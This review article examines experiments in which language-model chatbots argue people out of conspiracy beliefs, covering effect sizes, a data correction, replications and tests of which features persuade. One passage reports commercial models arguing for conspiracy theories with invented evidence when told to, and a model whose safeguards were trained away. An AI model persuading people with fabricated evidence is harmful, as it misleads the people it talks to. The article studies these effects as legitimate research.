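# Chatbots that correct false beliefs: does accuracy make them persuasive, and under what conditions?

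## Correcting false beliefs before chatbots, and what "accuracy-oriented" means

A correcting dialogue is a written conversation in which a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, argues against something a person believes. Since 2024, psychologists have run experiments in which volunteers have these conversations about a misconception, a belief that the available evidence contradicts. The volunteers rate their belief before and after, and the rating often falls. The size of the drop varies a good deal, and researchers are still working out how much it depends on the accuracy of the model's arguments.

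In this field, a correction is any message meant to move someone away from a misconception. Until recently, it was nearly always a static correction, a text that is the same for every reader, such as a fact sheet, a leaflet or a newspaper's fact-check. Science teachers use a type called refutation text, which states a common misconception, rejects it and explains the right answer. *The Effectiveness of Refutation Text in Confronting Scientific Misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of this research, a study that pools the results of many earlier ones.

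### Why conspiracy theories seemed immune to evidence

Much of the research with chatbots concerns conspiracy theories, which explain events as the result of secret plots by powerful people. Some plots are real, but many popular theories are plainly false, and psychologists have long treated belief in them as the standard example of a belief that evidence can't change.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand summarize the reasoning behind that view in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. A conspiracy theory can satisfy a psychological need for a sense of control, certainty, security or being different from the crowd. It can also tie the believer to a group. Believers therefore read new evidence with a preferred answer in mind and ignore whatever doesn't fit, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. If this is right, facts should do almost nothing to change the belief,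 because it doesn't depend on them.

Conspiracy theories also give believers a way to dismiss corrections. O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues (2023) point out in *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* that a believer can take any rebuttal as further proof of the cover-up and see the institution that issued it as an accomplice.

Costello and his co-authors suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they rarely answered believers' own evidence. People who believe the same theory often rely on quite different evidence. Of two people who think the US government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001, one may have been convinced by the way a building fell and the other by something an official said on television. A leaflet about steel beams gives the second person no reason to reconsider. Committed believers also tend to know their material better than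 whoever is arguing with them. The earlier failures could therefore mean either that believers don't care about evidence or that they had rarely seen their own evidence answered. Telling these apart requires giving each believer a well-informed reply to their particular reasons, which the team had a language model do in 2024.

### How researchers measure a change in belief

In most of these experiments, participants describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they find convincing and explain what convinced them. A language model condenses the answer into one statement, called the participant's focal belief, which is the subject of the conversation. The participant rates this statement on a slider from 0 points (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true), has the conversation, and then rates the statement again.

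Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, gave 333 people the standard version. Average belief fell 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6, so the average participant still leaned towards the theory afterwards. Of the 315 people who started above the midpoint, 52 finished below it.

Points are easy to picture but hard to carry from one study to another, because other researchers use seven-point scales or questionnaires with fifteen items. An effect size gets round this by dividing the change by the spread of the scores. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the distance between a typical participant's rating and the average. In this experiment it was 15.6 points before the conversation and 24.6 after, which averages to 20.1. The effect size, written d, is therefore

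10.9 ÷ 20.1 = 0.54.

By a common convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels deserve some suspicion because the effect size depends on which spread is used as the divisor. Dividing the same 10.9 points by the spread of the earlier ratings alone would have given 0.70. That spread was artificially narrow because the researchers admitted only people who started at 50 or above, so the ratings were bunched in the top half of the scale.

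The choice of question matters in the same way. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in the days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024. Compared with an unrelated chat, the correcting dialogue lowered people's focal belief by 6.95 points and their agreement that there had been "a cover-up or conspiracy" by 6.96 points. The drops were nearly identical, but the effect sizes were 0.38 and 0.27 because answers to the cover-up question varied more. A reader who compared only the effect sizes would conclude that the dialogue lowered the focal belief more.

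A bigger problem with a simple before-and-after drop is that the arguments may not have caused it. People who qualify for a study by giving a high rating tend to give a slightly lower one the next time, whatever happens in between (regression to the mean). Thinking about a belief can also weaken it. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, a chatbot asked believers about their reasons and doubts without offering any facts, and their conviction dropped. The drop was statistically indistinguishable from that among people who reflected on their reasons or doubts without a chatbot. Reflection even weakened harmless beliefs, such as the idea that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

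Researchers guard against this with random assignment. A computer picks at random who gets the correcting dialogue and who joins a comparison group that gets something else. The groups then start out alike on average, so a clear difference between them at the end must come from what happened during the experiment. What researchers can learn from the experiment depends on what the comparison group gets.

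The usual control is a chat with the same kind of model about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. It takes a similar amount of time and typing, so the comparison tests whether discussing the belief had any effect. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 14.6 points after the correcting dialogue and by 1.4 points after an unrelated chat, so there was some regression to the mean, but it was small.

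An unrelated chat is a weak comparison, though. Anyone considering deploying a chatbot will want to know whether a page of facts would work as well, and testing that requires a comparison group that reads one. Costello, Rabb and colleagues gave some participants a list of 15 facts about the shooting, with citations to news organizations. If the chatbot is more persuasive than the list, that justifies some of its extra cost. It would still be unclear why the chatbot did better, since a conversation differs from a list in length, in how closely it fits the reader and in the chance to object.

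In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues suggest that people might persuade about as well as the model if they could supply comparable evidence. Testing this requires a comparison with human persuaders, because comparing the model with a chat about cats and dogs or with a fact sheet can't show how well people would do.

Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if people stay to the end. In the experiment on the Trump shooting, 32 participants quit during or after the correcting dialogue, compared with 3 in the unrelated chat and none who read the list. If the model had annoyed the people who quit, leaving them out would make it look more persuasive than it was. Costello and colleagues counted all of them as having unchanged beliefs. This is a sensible precaution, but it would still overstate the effect if some of them had left believing more firmly than before.

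### What corrections achieved before language models

*The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis by Lukasz Stasielowicz, is the largest record of attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs, with 56 samples and 27,996 participants. The average effect was g = 0.16, where g is d with a small adjustment for sample size. That is about 3 points on a belief scale with a standard deviation of 20 points.

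Results varied widely around that average. Some interventions barely changed belief or even seemed to strengthen it, while those that checked specific claims and tailored their content to the belief could have effects above 0.3. In *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026), Stasielowicz says that carefully going through dates, quotations, numbers and contradictions tended to work better than ridicule or general lessons in scepticism. This partly supports the idea that earlier corrections failed because they weren't specific enough.

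Stasielowicz's estimate of 0.16 pools interventions of every kind, apparently including a handful of early studies with language models, so it doesn't show how well a good leaflet works. He also judged 82% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, in large part because people who read arguments against a conspiracy theory can easily guess what the experimenter hopes for. Most of the studies measured belief only immediately after the intervention.

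O'Mahony and colleagues reviewed a smaller and older set of 25 studies, published between 2013 and 2020, and reported results separately for each type of intervention. The effects of ordinary counterarguments ranged from d = 0.05, for appeals to empathy with the people conspiracy theories harm, to d = 0.37, for a rebuttal that also explained the motives and logical errors behind the theory. Two other approaches had much larger effects. Inoculation, which gives people a weakened version of a theory along with its refutation before they encounter the theory itself, reached d = 1.3 in one experiment. A three-month university course on telling science from pseudoscience reached d = 1.07. Neither approach is much help in a short conversation with someone who already believes the theory.

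These poor results may partly reflect how researchers measured belief. About 60% of the comparisons that O'Mahony and colleagues examined used questionnaires about a general tendency to see conspiracies behind events, and those scores change less readily than belief in a particular theory. In experiments with a focal belief, researchers measure the specific belief that the model argued against, so the results look better beside those of earlier studies than they would if all the studies had used the same questions.

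Corrections do much better when the false belief is new. In *Debunking*, Chan and colleagues (2017) pooled experiments that gave people misinformation and then corrected it. They found effect sizes between 1.14 and 1.33, though some of the false belief survived. The corrections worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons for the false claim, as long-standing conspiracy believers usually have.

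Researchers disagree about how to calculate the effect of correcting science misinformation. A widely cited result from Chan and Albarracín's meta-analysis put it near zero (d = 0.11). *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) traces that result to averaging how much corrections reduced false beliefs with how much false belief remained. *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) compares this to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five the dieter failed to lose. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín defend the averaging but put the effect of the corrections alone at d = 0.39.

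### Three things that "accuracy-oriented" can mean

Writers can check every sentence of a leaflet before anyone reads it, and they could do the same with the scripted answers of early chatbots on genetically modified food and COVID-19 vaccines. But a language model composes its arguments during the conversation, with no editor to read them first, so someone has to make it accurate in advance. There are at least three ways to try, and writers on the subject easily conflate them under words like "accurate" or "truthful".

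One is post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when its developer shapes how it behaves and what it refuses. A developer who rewards true answers at this stage gets a model that tends to give them regardless of who is using it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found what looks like an example when they instructed four commercial models to argue *for* conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Three of the models complied in 88 to 97% of conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complied in about 21%, and in most of the rest it argued against the theory instead. The experiment can't show which part of OpenAI's training was responsible, or whether rewards for truthfulness contributed. Post-training can also remove safeguards. For another experiment, the same team used a version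 of an older model, GPT-4o, from which further training had removed nearly all of them.

Another way is to instruct the model to be accurate. A chatbot's operator can write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation and the participant does not see. An instruction to persuade only with accurate claims is called a truth constraint. Costello and colleagues wrote one for GPT-4o that included the words "always use accurate and truthful arguments". A truth constraint is free and quick to add, which makes it convenient for experiments, but it is less useful as a safeguard because the next operator can delete it. It also depends on the model's ability to distinguish its true claims from its false ones.

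The remaining way is to supply the facts, either in documents the model must draw on or through a live web search. This matters most for recent events, because a model's training text may end before they happen. Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran a second experiment about a week after a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, and in 34 conversations the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered. An instruction to be truthful cannot fill such a gap, but supplied facts can if they are correct and cover what the particular believer asks about.

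Most experiments on dialogues that correct false beliefs use a commercial model as its developer released it, and the researchers write or vary the system prompt. Often those instructions aren't mainly about truth. In the 2024 experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to "very effectively persuade" people out of their belief, and in one condition of *Just the Facts* they told it to inform people instead of persuading them. The models' accuracy presumably owed a good deal to their earlier training and to most of the evidence being on the side they had to argue. The results are therefore evidence about particular models under particular instructions. They don't show how training a model harder for factual accuracy would affect its persuasiveness.

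## How a correcting dialogue works, and the 2024 experiment

Research on correcting dialogues grew quickly after Costello and colleagues published two experiments in *Science* in September 2024. They ran both between January and March of that year, using nearly the same design and recruiting paid American participants from an online survey panel.

### From a typed answer to a final rating

The researchers first had GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, score a short writing sample from each volunteer, and they screened out people whose answers made little sense. The remaining volunteers typed a description of a conspiracy theory they found credible. They were then shown their description and asked for the specific evidence or events behind their belief. In the second experiment, the researchers disabled pasting to discourage volunteers from having a chatbot write their answers.

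GPT-4 Turbo then condensed the answer into one sentence. The researchers told it to write an assertion the participant would agree with, without calling it a conspiracy theory or passing judgement on it. The participant rated this sentence from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded the roughly 9% of people in the second experiment who said the sentence misrepresented their view. They also excluded anyone who hadn't described an actual conspiracy theory or who gave a rating below 50. In the first experiment, 72% of the 1,055 people who reached this stage had a theory that qualified. The Kennedy assassination was the most common subject across the two experiments.

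A computer then assigned 60% of the participants to a correcting dialogue and 40% to a chat about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

The system prompt for the correcting dialogue contained the participant's theory, reasons and rating, so the model's first message could answer the evidence the participant had just typed. For example, if someone doubts that Lee Harvey Oswald killed Kennedy alone because of the path of one bullet, the model can start by addressing that path. If the person then brings up Oswald's own murder two days later, the model can address that next.

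The dialogue had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The researchers set no limit on the length of the model's messages, which often ran to hundreds of words with headings and lists, so each was something like a tailored essay. The model had no web access. The researchers instructed it to use simple language and base its arguments on the participant's own reasoning, but did not instruct it to be accurate. Afterwards, the participant rated the same sentence again.

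### How far belief fell

In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more after the correcting dialogue than after an unrelated chat (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). The intervals show roughly how far chance could have shifted these estimates. Costello and colleagues published these figures in 2024 but have since found errors in the data, described below, so the decimals deserve little weight.

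The best-known figure, 20%, means that the average belief rating fell by about a fifth, not that one believer in five gave up the theory. In the first experiment, the average fell from about 84 points to about 66, which is still closer to "probably true" (75) than to "uncertain" (50).

The share of people whose rating ended below 50 is a better guide to how many changed their minds. In the first experiment, it was 27.4% after the correcting dialogue and 2.4% after the unrelated chat, so the dialogue moved about 25 in every 100 people below the midpoint. Nearly three in four still rated their theory at 50 or above. The midpoint is a crude cutoff, since someone who slips from 52 to 48 crosses it but someone who drops from 100 to 55 doesn't. The 27.4% also looks high compared with the 17% in the first experiment of *Just the Facts*.

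The first result had an effect size of d = 1.15, far above the average of 0.16 that Stasielowicz found for earlier interventions. The gap is partly because Costello and colleagues divided the results by the spread of the starting ratings, which was artificially narrow. With a more ordinary spread of 20 points, the two effect sizes would be 0.84 and 0.62, still several times the earlier average.

The way the researchers measured belief may also have made the effect look larger, since people who have just written out their reasons for a belief may rate it differently from people who haven't. In the first experiment, participants rated 15 well-known theories before anyone asked them to write, and 303 of them later named a theory that closely matched one on the list. Measured by the list ratings, the dialogue lowered belief by 12.0 points, though the difference from 16.8 could partly reflect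 which theories were on the list. A smaller test on a panel with less attentive respondents found a drop of 11.0 points among 101 people, but it had no comparison group. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the dialogue lowered belief by 13.2 points more than an unrelated chat did. The 16.8-point estimate is the highest of these, and a drop of 11 to 13 points is probably a safer expectation.

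Even the lower figures are hard to reconcile with the view that evidence can't change beliefs that satisfy a psychological need. Costello and colleagues conclude that many believers had never seen good enough counterevidence. That plausibly explains the people who changed their minds a lot, but it works less well for the majority, who read a well-informed reply to their own reasons and stayed on the same side of the scale. They may have had other evidence that the three rounds didn't address. Needs and loyalties may also sustain the belief for some of them, which Costello and colleagues accept as possible.

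### Two months later

The researchers asked participants in the first experiment for the same ratings again after 10 days and after two months. The reduction in belief persisted in the correcting group, whose average changed by 0.03 points between the end of the conversation and the two-month follow-up, with a confidence interval extending little more than 2 points in either direction.

The main weakness is dropout, which reached about 32% in the correcting group and 31% in the comparison group by two months. Those who left had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed, but people whom the model had annoyed or barely persuaded may still have been more likely to skip the follow-up. Costello and colleagues reran the analysis, pessimistically assuming that missing participants had returned to their original rating, and still found a difference of 12.7 points. However, they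 used a missing share of 14%, which is close to the dropout after 10 days. If everyone missing at two months had returned to their original rating, the difference would be roughly 0.68 × 16.8, or 11 points.

### Other theories and intended actions

The researchers also used the list of 15 theories to test whether doubt spread to theories the model hadn't discussed. After they removed any that matched the participant's focal belief, average belief in the rest fell by 3.1 points in the correcting group and rose by 1.6 points in the comparison group. Participants already doubted most of the list, giving it an average rating of about 38, so belief had little room to fall further. Among theories that participants had believed beforehand, the average fell by 9.4 points in the correcting group and 3.3 in the comparison group. Two months later, a difference of 5.3 points remained.

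This spillover is welcome if people became more careful with evidence, since they should then doubt false theories but keep believing true ones. If they merely learned to reject anything that sounds like a conspiracy, they would doubt both. The researchers had included three real plots among the theories, one of them MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The gap between belief in the true and the false theories ended up 1.5 points wider in the correcting group than in the comparison group. That suggests more careful thinking, but the result fell just short of statistical significance, so the question is still open.

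In the second experiment, the researchers asked participants what they intended to do. After a correcting dialogue, participants were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and more willing to ignore or argue against people who believed it. Intentions to join a protest in support of the theory were already low and dropped slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant.

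Costello and colleagues also tried to measure something closer to real behaviour. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asked the participant whether they wanted to sign. But many of the petitions did not clearly oppose the theory. For someone who believed that the government was hiding aliens, the model wrote a petition for more government transparency about aliens, which a believer would happily sign. The researchers paid outside readers to check the petitions, and a majority of readers agreed that the text opposed the theory in only 199 of 404 cases. The researchers dropped the measure, so the experiment has no evidence about what people actually did.

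### Were the model's claims true?

To check the model's accuracy, Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker. They chose representative conversations from each of the 11 main groups of theories, and the fact-checker assessed all 128 claims the model made in them. The fact-checker rated 127 claims true, one misleading and none false, and found no political slant in any of them.

That is a very good record for a model that nobody had told to be accurate, but 128 claims is a small sample from roughly 1,300 correcting dialogues. Even if the claims had been drawn at random, a true error rate of 2% could have produced no false ones. The uncertainty is larger than that, because claims from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together. Checking individual claims also can't rule out that the model misled people by leaving things out.

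The check doesn't show that accuracy made the model persuasive, either. Everyone in the correcting group talked to the same kind of model under the same instructions, so the researchers couldn't compare it with a less accurate version. They noted that a model free to invent evidence might make more compelling arguments.

### The errors in the data

In June 2026, *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while the journal looks into it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two faults. The code behind the published results didn't apply the rules for including participants as the paper described them, and a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. These faults would have made some of the published numbers hard to reproduce.

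The samples in the authors' manuscript, of 774 and 1,553 people, add up to 2,327, but the abstract gives a total of 2,190. The larger sample seems to include people whose belief the model had summarized badly, although the researchers wrote that they had excluded these people.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported the problems to *Science* themselves, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Four months earlier, the paper had won a prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal. They told *Science* that their corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch that no finding or conclusion would change, but declined to give details while the journal was reviewing the new analysis.

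On 29 September 2026, the authors added corrected data to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The corrected samples contain 748 and 1,346 people, 2,094 in all, of whom 2,044 gave ratings both before and after the dialogue. The revised abstract still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasts two months. The archive's description gives no corrected versions of the 16.8-point, 12.3-point or 27.4% figures, and refers readers to a companion archive for a summary of the changes. *Science* had apparently not published a correction by early December 2026.

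A correction of this size is unlikely to undo the result. The first sample shrank by 26 people. Even if all 26 came from the correcting group, which had about 460 members, and each had dropped by 50 points more than the group's average, removing them would reduce the average fall by only about 3 points. This assumes that the correction only removed people. If it removed more than 26 and added others, the estimate could have moved further.

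### Repeat experiments and a contrary result

Experiments with new participants are a stronger check than a reanalysis because errors in the 2024 dataset can't affect them. The same team has found the effect several times since, including in *Just the Facts* and in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025). In the second paper, the effect appeared even when participants believed they were talking to a human.

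Other teams have also found the effect. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments there. The Retraction Watch article gives no sample sizes or averages for these experiments, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is. In August 2026, a Dutch and German team reported that chatbots also reduced belief in conspiracy theories about health (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*).

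By contrast, a University of Maryland master's thesis, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (Conway, 2025), found almost no change in belief among people who had supported Donald Trump in 2020 and thought fraud had affected that election's result. After they discussed the alleged fraud with a version of ChatGPT for three rounds, the median change in their confidence was zero, and the average went from 81.7 to 81.9 on a scale up to 100.

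Only 15 people had this conversation, while another 10 talked about music. Most of the 15 hardly moved, but one person's confidence fell by 40 points and another's rose by 20. The changes had a standard deviation of 14.5 points, so the margin of error around the average is about

2.14 × 14.5 ÷ √15 = 8 points.

The result is therefore compatible with a real fall of 7 points, though it fits poorly with one of 17.

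Conway also tested a model set up to encourage reflection without directly challenging people's beliefs. Some participants noticed the lack of substance, and one wrote, "AI never gave me any facts to review and ponder." In practice, the model may have been closer to the "street epistemologist" chatbot than to the one Costello and colleagues used. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues report that conversations tailored to people's beliefs did reduce election denial.

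### Were participants just being polite?

All of these results depend on people reporting their own beliefs, and people in experiments sometimes give the answer they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Participants here can easily guess that answer, because they spend eight minutes with a program that argues against their belief and are then asked the same question about it again. Stasielowicz had the same worry about older studies.

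Comparing the correcting dialogue with an unrelated chat controls for regression to the mean but not for any politeness. After a correcting dialogue, people may lower their ratings to please the researchers, but people who have just been discussing cats have no reason to think that the researchers want a lower rating.

The two-month follow-up is some evidence that participants didn't lower their ratings only to be agreeable, since they would have had to do it again in a short survey with no chatbot. The follow-up also makes it unlikely that the drop was a passing mood or a reaction to having just lost an argument. The evidence is weaker for participants who remembered what the study was about. The same researchers were asking the same question, and a wish to look consistent would also have kept the ratings steady.

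The spillover to other theories has a similar weakness. Participants who guessed that the researchers wanted less belief in conspiracy theories could have lowered their ratings for every theory on the list.

A neater test comes from the few participants in the second experiment who named a plot that really happened, such as MK Ultra. If people lowered their ratings just to be polite, they should have done so for true theories too. Belief in the true theories rose by 6.5 points relative to the comparison group, and Costello and colleagues found that this differed significantly from the result for other theories. But fewer than 20 participants named a true theory, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

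Conway's participants had much the same reason to be polite, yet most of them didn't change their ratings. This is weak evidence, from only 15 people, that a chatbot's evident disapproval isn't enough to lower people's ratings. Costello and colleagues later found that belief rises when a model argues *for* a conspiracy theory, but that doesn't distinguish persuasion from politeness, since polite participants would go along with that as well.

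Politeness could account for some of the 12 to 17 points, but the 2024 data don't show how much. A better test would measure behaviour that participants don't connect with the experiment, such as which accounts they follow or what they share online in the months afterwards.

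## Which part of the conversation changes minds

Several things in a correcting dialogue could change someone's mind. The model supplies facts that may be new to the believer, chosen to answer the reasons that person gave. Its tone is polite, and it often acknowledges that a worry makes sense before disagreeing. It asks questions, which may help people notice gaps in their own case, and it answers the third objection as fully as the first. Some people may simply defer to a machine they consider neutral. Comparing the dialogue with an unrelated chat can't show which of these matters.

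### Eight versions of one conversation

In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues changed the conversation one feature at a time. They randomly assigned 1,290 believers to eight versions, all using GPT-4. The standard version closely followed the 2024 original.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Participants | Average fall in belief (points) | Difference from standard (95% interval) |
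|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 | – |
| Inform only | Told the model to give accurate information about the evidence instead of persuading | 127 | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to +4.9) |
| Short | Told the model to keep its messages as short as possible | 137 | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to +6.9) |
| No facts | Told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
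| Warning | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to +2.5) |
| Debate | Told participants that they and the AI would each try to persuade the other | 131 | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to +4.9) |
| General statement | Left the participant's own evidence out of the sentence they rated | 164 | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to +6.1) |
| Early rating | Asked for the first rating before participants elaborated on their evidence | 137 | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to +3.4) |

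The differences in the last column allow for how strongly people believed at the start, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the averages.

Only the no-facts version clearly did worse. Its system prompt banned counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations and any other reasoned persuasion, but told the model to be clear that it considered the theory false. The model used stories, comparisons and appeals to feeling instead. It compared the Illuminati's supposed control of the world to organizing a potluck dinner for thousands of guests, and the believer's rating fell from 85 to 65. It asked someone who thought the US government had orchestrated the 11 September attacks to imagine the heartache of the victims' families, and that person's rating stayed at 60. The average no-facts conversation contained 0.7 specific, checkable claims, compared with 12.5 in the standard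 version.

Even the fall of 3.8 points may overstate the effect of the no-facts conversations. This experiment had no group that discussed an unrelated topic, but such a group in the second experiment dropped by 1.4 points. The 95% interval for the no-facts version runs from 1.4 to 6.3 points, so regression to the mean could explain nearly all of the fall. In a 2025 version of the paper, with 1,297 participants, Costello and colleagues had reported a null effect for the no-facts version.

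The ban on reasoning also did not keep out every argument. The model asked one participant to think how hard it is to keep a secret among a few friends, and then to imagine keeping one across the world for centuries. This is a well-known argument against large conspiracies, phrased as a comparison, and the participant's belief fell by 25 points. The effect might have been even smaller under a stricter ban.

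The no-facts result also suggests that participants don't lower their ratings only out of politeness. The model disagreed with them in this version too, so polite participants had a similar reason to give way, yet ratings barely moved. The disagreement was slightly less clear in this version, where 13% of participants wrote that the AI hadn't really disagreed with them, compared with 7.5% in the other versions. Some people may also need a respectable argument before they give way out of politeness. Still, a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain why belief fell almost three times as far when the model gave evidence.

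### Warmth, neutrality and patience

Friendliness mattered little. Costello and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, rate the first message of each conversation for 16 persuasive techniques. Messages in the inform-only and short versions scored more than one standard deviation below those in the standard version on rapport, but these versions reduced belief at least as much. The no-facts model was as warm as the standard one, but its warmth didn't make up for the missing arguments.

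None of these models was rude, however. In Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), Rand concluded that politeness wasn't the key factor but guessed that an outright rude chatbot would do worse. The debate version doesn't test that guess, because the researchers changed only what they told participants, and the model, which had the standard instructions, presumably stayed polite.

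The warning tests whether people change their minds because they think the AI is impartial. It was one added sentence telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was not true. Belief still fell by 9.1 points. Costello told Nautilus, a science magazine, that people seem to respond to the information itself more than to trust in AI. But the warning was mild, and the same instructions described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental". Participants were told that the AI would try to change their minds but had no reason to think it was biased. The lack of perceived bias may matter, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports the effect named in its title.

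Long messages weren't necessary either. The short version cut the model's output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and the number of factual claims by about a third. Belief fell by 13.8 points, the largest drop of the eight versions, though the difference from the standard version could easily be due to chance.

A second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, GPT-5.2, tested the value of going back and forth. Some participants had the usual three-round dialogue, while others read a single message that answered the reasons they had given and could not reply. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue and 11.8 after the single message. Relative to the unrelated chat, the message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect (interval 58% to 101%). Further rounds may therefore add something, but most of the effect came from the first answer. More people also quit the dialogue (5.1%)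 than the single message (0.8%), and counting everyone who quit as unchanged narrows the gap to about 2 points.

The two changes to the measurement rule out the possibility that participants came to doubt only a detail of their evidence and not the plot itself. Participants normally rate a sentence that may include their own evidence, so doubt about that evidence alone could lower their rating. But belief fell just as far when the sentence left their evidence out, and about as far when people gave their first rating before elaborating on their evidence.

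These comparisons are too imprecise to show that warmth, neutrality or length contributes nothing. With around 130 people in most groups, the first experiment could reliably detect only a loss of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the standard effect. The warning, for example, could have reduced the effect by several points undetected. The researchers also removed these features one at a time, and a model that was blunt, brief and openly partisan might do much worse than a model with only one of those traits.

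Every model in *Just the Facts* received the participant's own explanation, including the one that couldn't use facts, so no version removed tailoring. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial political issues. But its customization was microtargeting, which fits a message to the kind of person reading it. That differs from answering the particular evidence that convinced someone, and from appealing to a person's values, as Hopkins and colleagues did in dialogues about election denial. It is therefore still unclear from *Just the Facts* how much of the effect would remain if the model gave good evidence that didn't address the believer's own reasons.

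### Asking questions instead of giving facts

Street epistemology is a style of conversation in which one person asks another how they came to hold a belief and how reliable that process was, without arguing back. The chatbot in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* imitated this style, asking people for their reasons without telling them they were wrong. The model in the no-facts experiment did almost the reverse, telling people they were wrong without giving reasons.

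The researchers surveyed 2,036 American adults in April 2024. Three quarters of them discussed a conspiracy theory, and the rest discussed a harmless claim about food. For each person in the first group, the researchers chose a theory that the person had rated at least 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a rating as close to 8 as possible. They then randomly assigned these people to talk to the chatbot, write down their reservations about the theory, or write down their reasons for believing it. The chatbot asked about reasons first and then about doubts. The food group wrote down their reservations about the food claim.

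Belief fell in all four groups, and no two groups differed significantly (p-values ranged from 0.074 to 0.915, all above the conventional 0.05 cutoff). If anything, the people who wrote down their reservations without a chatbot seemed to change the most.

The study also lacked a group that only rated the belief twice, so we can't tell how much of the drop was regression to the mean. In the early-rating version of *Just the Facts*, people rated their theory before elaborating on their evidence and gave it 82.5 points on average. People who elaborated first gave it 80.5. The comparison is rough because the two groups rated slightly different sentences, and a 2-point gap could easily be chance, but it gives little reason to think that spelling out one's evidence weakens a belief much.

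Questions also seemed least effective with the most committed people. Belief didn't fall significantly among people who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate, or among the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies behind events in general. In the seven versions tested in *Just the Facts* that allowed evidence, belief still fell by an average of 8.0 points among people who called their theory very or extremely important to their understanding of the world. The two studies measured commitment differently, so this comparison is only weak evidence that presenting facts persuades people whom questions don't.

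### Elections without facts

Taking facts away also made models less persuasive about political candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of two candidates before national elections. In Canada, 1,530 people rated their preference from 0 (Mark Carney) to 100 (Pierre Poilievre). After ordinary dialogues, those who heard the case for Poilievre were 10.0 points closer to him than those who heard the case for Carney, adjusting for their initial ratings. When the researchers told the models to avoid facts and evidence, this gap shrank by 5.9 points (95% interval 2.5 to 9.3). Before the Polish presidential election, the same instruction shrank a 9.9-point gap by 7.7 points (3.7 to 11.8).

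Banning facts therefore removed about 60% of the effect in Canada, nearly 80% in Poland, and about two thirds of the fall in belief in *Just the Facts*. These participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), which is consistent with the warning's small effect on conspiracy believers.

### Evidence or the appearance of evidence?

As Costello and colleagues acknowledge, the ban on facts also removed the names, dates, measurements, sources and step-by-step arguments that make a message look well informed. The effect of the ban therefore doesn't show that the facts themselves change minds. None of their eight versions varied whether the model's claims were true.

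Participants could not easily tell whether the model's claims were accurate. The average standard conversation contained about 26 factual claims, far more than anyone could check in a few minutes. In one, the model gave a temperature for the steel in the World Trade Center and credited it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A reader who doesn't look this up knows only that the model gave a number and an official source, and might have found the wrong number just as convincing.

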